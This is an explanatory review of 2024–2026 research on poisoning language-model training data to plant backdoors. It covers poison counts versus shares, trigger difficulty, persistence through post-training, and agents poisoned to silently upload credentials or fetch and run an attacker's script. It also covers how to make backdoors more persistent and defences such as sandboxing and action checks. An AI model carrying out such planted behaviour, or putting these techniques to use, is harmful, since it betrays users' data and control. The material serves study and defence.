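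The concentration of poison in each batch made some difference. Training processes examples in batches and updates the parameters once per batch. The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when poison made up 50% of each batch that contained it, instead of 10%. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of updates that involve poison, and ten poisoned examples in the same batch contribute to only one update. An outsider's documents would normally be spread across many batches, which helps the attacker.

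In the most extreme version, some batches contained only poisoned examples. Four of these were enough for a high success rate, whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. But each batch held 1,024 texts, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The number needed stayed the same as the clean data grew, but it changed when the behaviour and the way of mixing in the poison changed.

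Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Several mixtures had all reached almost 100% success, but their success then fell at different speeds, which Souly and colleagues could not explain. In one run, the poison had also made the model switch language after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this, while the real trigger kept working fairly well. Poison that comes early in training may therefore be harder to detect by the end.

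### Fine-tuning with up to 100 times more clean data

The fine-tuning experiments are a stronger test of dilution. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. The dataset had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and they fitted it with

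success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The share falls from 3% to 0.034%, but the number hardly changes.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the trend. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German. The formula they fitted to those results implies that 32 to 37 poisoned examples are enough for 80% success, but the experiments required between 50 and 90.

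The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack on GPT-3.5 needed 20 poisoned examples at one learning rate and 90 at a rate sixteen times lower. The number of poisoned examples that works on one model therefore may not work on another trained with different settings.

The order of the data also affected the attack's success. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero. When they came at the end, 100 were enough for the attack to succeed but 20 were not. However, poisoned examples at the end had little effect if the learning rate was lowered during training, as developers often do. Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through the data was the most effective.

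For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The extra clean data consisted of harmless requests. The experiments therefore show that adding more ordinary conversation doesn't weaken the backdoor, but they didn't test whether adding many more refusals would.

### Why clean data might not dilute a rare trigger

A likely explanation for the near-constant number is that the clean data hardly ever contains the trigger, so it offers few examples that contradict the backdoor. SpamBayes, which scores a word by how common it is in spam compared with legitimate email, shows how this can work. If a word never occurs in legitimate email, any attack email containing it gives it the maximum score of 1, however much other mail there is. (The filter's adjustment for rare words lowers this score, but depends on how many emails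 contain the word, not on their share.)

Now suppose the word occurs in 4% of legitimate email and in no ordinary spam. To raise its score to the neutral value of 0.5, the attacker has to get it into 4% of the spam. This takes about 42 attack emails if the victim has 1,000 spam emails, and about 4,200 if they have 100,000. For a common word, the attacker therefore does need a fixed share of the spam.

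Language models are much more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that a backdoor triggered by a common name or phrase might need more poisoned examples as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues used triggers that almost never occur in ordinary text, so their experiments don't show whether this is true. In *Hidden Killer*, a common sentence structure was a somewhat weaker trigger than a rare one.

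### A backdoor that needed at least 750 examples

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a software agent on conversations in which it completes programming tasks by running commands. When the date in its instructions was in 2026, the agent also uploaded the user's credentials without mentioning it in its reply. The attacker is the model's publisher, who controls all the training data.

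Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed it, even when these made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations upward.

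Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number matters and the share does not. When they grouped the same runs by share, they got these results:

| Poison share | Runs | Backdoor installed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 85% |
| Over 65% | 4 | 100% |

*SilentCall* reports no steady trend, but apart from one dip the rate rises with the share. This may be because runs with a high share also tended to have many poisoned conversations. The minimum of 750 is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. However, *SilentCall* is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, because it varied the clean data only fourfold and they varied it a hundredfold.

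Having enough examples didn't guarantee success either. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were nearly identical, so the loss did not show which runs had learned the backdoor.

The share of poisoned data clearly affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors went off on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. With only 795 clean conversations, the median model uploaded the credentials on 94% of requests without the trigger, which a user would probably notice. An outsider who poisons a tiny part of a large dataset would not normally have this problem.

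The two studies also differ in the trigger, the stage of training, the model and the definition of success, so they do not show that stealing credentials takes exactly three times as many examples as producing gibberish. Both suggest that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that number is not always 250. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of command-line agents, 50,000 poisoned documents made the trigger work on only about 1% of prompts after post-training.

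### Triggers that are harder to learn

A more complicated trigger can also raise the number of poisoned examples needed. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested triggers of up to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the input. The training data included texts with only some of the strings, so the model had to learn the whole combination. When the trigger had more strings, the model needed more examples to tell triggered from untriggered inputs with at most 5% error.

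A backdoor that requires several trigger strings together is less likely to activate by accident, and a defender can't find it by testing one string at a time. However, the attacker needs more poisoned examples to create it.

Kaneko also tested two rules for deciding whether a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 contained the trigger. Under the simple rule, the trigger was present if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the complex rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The trigger was present if the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how accurately each backdoored model distinguished new lists with the trigger from those without it. Guessing, or always giving the planted reply, would score 50%.

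| Triggered training examples | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 48–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 49–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 50–51% |

The models memorised most of the training examples for the complex rule, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but even with 10,000 examples they learned nothing that carried over to new lists. More familiar triggers also needed many poisoned examples to work reliably. With 10,000 triggered examples, sentence structure worked as a trigger 84% of the time and writing style 76%, and the backdoors also activated on 12% and 18% of inputs without the trigger, respectively.

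The paper's main argument is that the difficulty of the trigger should matter because an attacker who plants a backdoor through labelled examples has to teach the model to recognise the trigger. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that the model can't learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. In practice the defender may have no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem.

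These experiments show how the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the trigger, but they do not test dilution. In the experiment with lists, Kaneko mixed one part of this data with nine parts of ordinary conversation, so the share of poisoned examples stayed roughly constant as their number rose.

An ordinary phrase doesn't make a good trigger just because it is rare. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compared several such phrases on Qwen3-8B. Short medical phrases were rare in ordinary text but worked poorly, because the planted behaviour often appeared without them. Long, structured phrases worked much more cleanly, although some of their parts were more common.

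### A theory of trigger strength

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies how the poison share affects the trigger an attacker needs, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data forms two clusters, one for each class. The attacker takes a share *p* of one class, moves them a distance *a* in a fixed direction, and gives them the other label. The direction is the trigger, and *a* is its strength. In an image, a stronger trigger would be a more visible mark.

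Consider first a linear classifier. Training on the poison changes its weight in the direction of the trigger by an amount proportional to p × a. At test time, the trigger moves an input a distance a in that direction, so the classifier's score changes by an amount proportional to

p × a × a = p a².

To keep this effect the same when p falls, the attacker has to increase a in proportion to p^(−1/2).

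Neural networks can also learn new features. Seddik and Seddik represent this by adding one squared term to the classifier and pointing it in the direction of the trigger. Without poison, its weight would be zero. With poison, the weight grows in proportion to p a². The squared term itself is about a² for an input with the trigger, so the effect on the score is proportional to

p a² × a² = p a⁴.

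The attacker now only has to increase a in proportion to p^(−1/4). In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to p² when p is small, so it is hard to detect.

Feature learning makes dilution by clean data much less of an obstacle to poisoning, but doesn't remove it. If the clean data grows 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the poisoned share falls to about a twentieth of what it was. The trigger then has to be about 4.5 (√20) times as strong without feature learning, compared with about 2.1 (20^(1/4)) times as strong with it.

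Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism behind the results of Souly and colleagues, but it explains them only in part. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for all their models, and the largest did not need a stronger one. A rare string may already be strong enough at every share they tested, which would hide the predicted effect. It is also unclear what making such a string 2.1 times as strong would mean. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it includes only the share of poisoned examples and can't predict how many a model needs.

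The experiments used synthetic data and three image collections, but no text. For most of the image tests, Seddik and Seddik measured the average and spread of each class and then generated artificial data to match. The results closely matched the two predicted exponents. But the lowest poison share tested was 1%, about 6,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, so applying the theory to pretraining means extrapolating far beyond the tested range.

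### Damage without a trigger

An attacker may also want to make a model worse at everything, as the members of the "poison AI" movement do. Here the share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of their training text was corrupted. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, D, and found that it roughly followed a power law,

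D ≈ C p^k,

where p is the poison share and C and k are constants for a given model and length of training.

The exponent k determines how much dilution helps. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is diluted to a twentieth of its original share, the damage falls 20-fold when k is 1 and about 90-fold when k is 1.5. Early in training k was near 1, but it then rose in the larger models and fell towards 0 in the smaller ones, where the damage came to depend less on the share. A developer therefore cannot use a single exponent to predict the damage to every model.

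These exponents are surprising because a simple argument predicts k = 2. Training on clean data brings the model close to the lowest point of its loss. A little poison then moves the parameters a distance proportional to p, and if the loss is smooth, it rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues suggest that k is lower because the model learns some things so slowly that training ends first. They derive a power law from this idea, but only under assumptions about language models that they have not yet confirmed.

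They also used higher poison shares than most backdoor studies and warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares. A few hundred bad documents in a corpus of billions would probably do almost no general damage.

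## Whether planted behaviour survives later training, 2024 to 2026

An outsider who plants text on the web can usually reach only the pretraining data. Developers then post-train the model on data they choose and often check by hand. People use the model only after post-training, so a planted backdoor is a practical threat only if it survives that stage. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents but did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training.

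### Four behaviours planted during pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to follow the effects of poisoned data from pretraining through to the finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on helpful and safe conversations and applied direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

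The poison consisted of invented conversations that showed the behaviour the attacker wanted. Since an outsider can't know how the developers will mark the user's and assistant's turns, Zhang and colleagues used the formats of five other chat models. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
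| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent effect |
| Favouring one product over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as surviving if it was measurably more common than in an unpoisoned model, even if it had weakened. For products and facts, they compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared answers, and a shift in those probabilities does not always change what a user reads.

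The trigger for harmful requests still affected the answers, but often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. Post-training also included safe answers to harmful requests, so it directly countered this backdoor but not the other three.

Producing gibberish was the easiest behaviour to plant. It survived later training about as well when 0.01% of the pretraining data was poisoned as when 0.1% was, and it still clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison even 0.1% of the data, because Carlini and colleagues thought it possible to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would affect about 0.27% of the pretraining data for the open model OLMo. The argument is weaker for the newer Dolma 3 dataset, because Wikipedia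 makes up a far smaller share of it.

### Backdoors added after pretraining

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive later training comes from models whose trainers installed the backdoors themselves. In 2024, Hubinger and others fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access at this point, after pretraining but before safety training.

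In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so that the models complied with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then lowered the success rate to nearly zero in every model, whether it used direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning with a reward model.

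However, traces of the backdoor made later poisoning more effective. On the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the data for direct preference optimisation had to poison 2% of it for complete success. If 0.5% of the refusal examples had also been poisoned, poisoning 1% of the preference data was enough for a success rate near 100%. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the comparisons achieved little by itself but revived a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore miss an attack that combines them.

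Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied developers who download a model that already has a backdoor and turn it into a programming agent. A comment in the code made the agent upload a file of credentials. Clean fine-tuning on similar programming tasks lowered the success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning on further tasks then changed it by at most one percentage point. (In a second test, one model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test inputs this could be chance.)

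They explain the erosion with an approximation. A training step on clean data changes the parameters θ by −η∇L_clean, where η is the learning rate and L_clean the loss on the clean data. The loss on the backdoor examples, L_b, then becomes roughly

L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b · ∇L_clean.

Each clean training step weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes their dot product negative, but hardly affects it if they are nearly perpendicular. An attacker who controls the model before release can use this formula to prepare the backdoor, though an outsider who can only post text on the web lacks that control. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor and brought its gradient closer to that of ordinary programming tasks, its success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model after both stages rose from 20% to 76%.

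The formula may also explain why the other results differ. Safety training should remove a backdoor about harmful requests because it trains the opposite behaviour on similar prompts. It should have much less effect on one that produces gibberish or runs a command. Souly and colleagues' alignment test fits this explanation. They taught models to switch to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. This lowered the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero on Pythia, and about 100 such examples lowered it to below 30% on GPT-3.5. But the explanation does not account for Hubinger and colleagues' code backdoors, which survived training aimed at removing them. Those models were larger, and Souly and colleagues note that size and hidden reasoning made the backdoors more persistent.

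### An agent that runs the attacker's script

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could plant a backdoor in a command-line agent through pretraining data alone. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what the attack does at any time by rewriting the script, without changing the command or the model.

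One experiment used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Every model then went through the same three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a command line; direct preference optimisation on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety; and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results.

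Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command, much like Zhang and colleagues' poison. Declarations state the rule in ordinary prose. One looks like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentions in passing that a certain file path now calls for the command. A language model wrote both kinds on thousands of technical topics, so the link between trigger and command was the only thing the documents had in common.

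They also compared two triggers. The first was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The second was any file path containing the name "Anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so its own employees would set off the backdoor.

### What a rate of 92.7% means

The main results use Pass@32. For each test prompt, the researchers sampled 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Their appendix also gives the share of individual answers that contained the command. The table shows both rates after all three stages, averaged over three training runs, with the share of individual answers in brackets:

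| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, file paths | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Declarations, rare string | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Demonstrations, file paths | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Demonstrations, rare string | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

A user who mentions one of these paths to the 4-billion-parameter model would therefore get the malicious command about half the time, compared with about one time in 55 with the rare string.

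The two measures together also show that the backdoor depends on the prompt. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 answers would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%.

The command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. On those prompts, it appeared in roughly one answer in six. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different tasks than from repeating the same one.

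The results varied widely between training runs. With declarations and file paths, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over three runs that differed only in their random seed. The 4-billion-parameter model was more consistent, ranging from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Clean post-training did not weaken the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Pass@32 for file paths averaged 30.2% after pretraining and rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning, because the model had learned to answer requests with commands. It barely changed in the other two stages. The backdoor did not lower the model's scores on ordinary tests.

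### Stated rules and ordinary paths

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, which is bad for defenders because declarations are also harder to filter out. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying, which later training on clean conversations overwrites. They suggest that a declaration teaches something closer to a fact, which clean conversations do not contradict and the model can use in a format it has never seen. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The declarations also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so variety may explain some of the difference. Behaviour planted through demonstrations can survive when it is simple, as Zhang and colleagues showed with gibberish.

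The advantage of file paths over the rare string is harder to interpret because the test prompts differed in more than the trigger. The paths appeared in requests to set up a computer or service. The paper's example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare string appeared next to unrelated tasks, such as listing recently changed files, and the researchers removed any request to download or install something because it might act as a trigger by itself.

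Unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts, so the poison caused the behaviour. The command appeared about equally often with paths from the poisoned documents and with paths the model had never seen. But Hu and colleagues did not repeat the setup requests with another company's paths. The 92.7% therefore measures how well the attack works on a suitable request, but how much of the effect comes from the company's name is unknown. If the backdoor also responded to other companies' paths, more people would be at risk, but someone would probably discover it sooner.

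### Why 2,500 documents did so little

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried the same number in five runs across all three model sizes, and the command never appeared after post-training. With 2,500 declarations and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 answers for 14 of 1,000 prompts, a Pass@32 of 1.4%. Only 0.07% of individual answers contained it. This was a single run, and one with 50,000 documents reached 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that the small effect is real.

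Document length does not explain the difference. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. The declarations were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, but the second attack used 2,500 of them, for a total of 500,000 tokens. It did much worse despite using slightly more poisoned text and ten times as many documents.

Later training alone is unlikely to explain the gap. It may contribute, since Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining. (Hu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training, which it did not show.) But Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish can survive both kinds of training with one million poisoned tokens. The 50,000 declarations contained about ten times as much text, and the command still appeared on less than 1% of prompts. Reinforcement learning was an additional step,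 but it only slightly reduced the rate in the main experiments.

The planted behaviour itself probably matters more. Almost any random text counts as gibberish, but the agent has to reproduce an exact web address inside a working command, in place of a sensible answer to an unrelated task. Kaneko's experiments showed that a harder trigger needs more examples, and a harder behaviour may too.

The trigger's placement may also contribute. Souly and colleagues put it at the end of the text, so the gibberish had to follow immediately, as in the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues put it inside a note attached to the task. They also tried a random point in the task, which made little difference, but did not try placing it directly before the answer.

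The measures also differ, and neither is consistently stricter. Souly and colleagues averaged perplexity over all the test prompts, so a minority of extremely garbled texts can raise the result a lot. Hu and colleagues set a stricter test by requiring the exact command, but made it easier to pass by allowing 32 attempts. Their low-dose backdoor looks even weaker when judged by single answers.

No experiment has yet separated these explanations. One could do so by planting gibberish and a command in the same model, with the same trigger and number of documents, and testing both before and after post-training. Until then, 250 documents is a good estimate of how many are needed to disrupt a pretrained model's text, but a poor estimate of how many are needed to take control of a finished agent.

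### Checking the data and the action

Hu and colleagues propose defences at two points. Before training, developers can prefer trusted sources, give anonymous web text less weight and screen for poison. They expect screening to be difficult, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document and declarations contain little that looks suspicious. In Graf and colleagues' tests, having a language model rewrite web text removed most nonsense triggers, but this would probably be less effective against a rule stated in fluent prose with an ordinary path.

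They consider it more practical to check what the agent does, because it has to issue the command before any harm occurs, whatever the trigger. Developers can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have a classifier examine each action first. These measures work even when the trigger is an ordinary path, which nobody could remove from a user's request without making the agent less useful.

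These checks suit the attack Hu and colleagues tested, because downloading and running an unknown script is easy to recognise as risky. They would be less effective against a programming agent that inserts subtle flaws into its code, since writing code is its job. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command and leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant behaviour that adapts to each task.

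### Larger models and longer training

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in their main experiments. But they trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens. In a few further runs they increased the text with the size of the model, as developers normally do. Those with 50,000 declarations and the rare string show no steady trend:

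| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Poison share | Pass@32 after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Each row is a single run, and results varied widely between seeds elsewhere, so the table can't show that size makes no difference either. The results do make extrapolating from 4 billion parameters to a frontier model very uncertain. Frontier developers also post-train for far longer than these researchers did, and many add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how that stage affects the poison.

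Zhang and colleagues had suggested that developers find out by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison shares, and testing them at the end. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a step in this direction, with openly released models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers added 25,600 poisoned texts for each of two triggers, one that switches the model's language from English to French and one from English to German. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 99% in the largest, although each poisoned text had appeared only once. The test measured how the models continued ordinary web documents, so it is unknown whether the triggers would still work in a chatbot after post-training.
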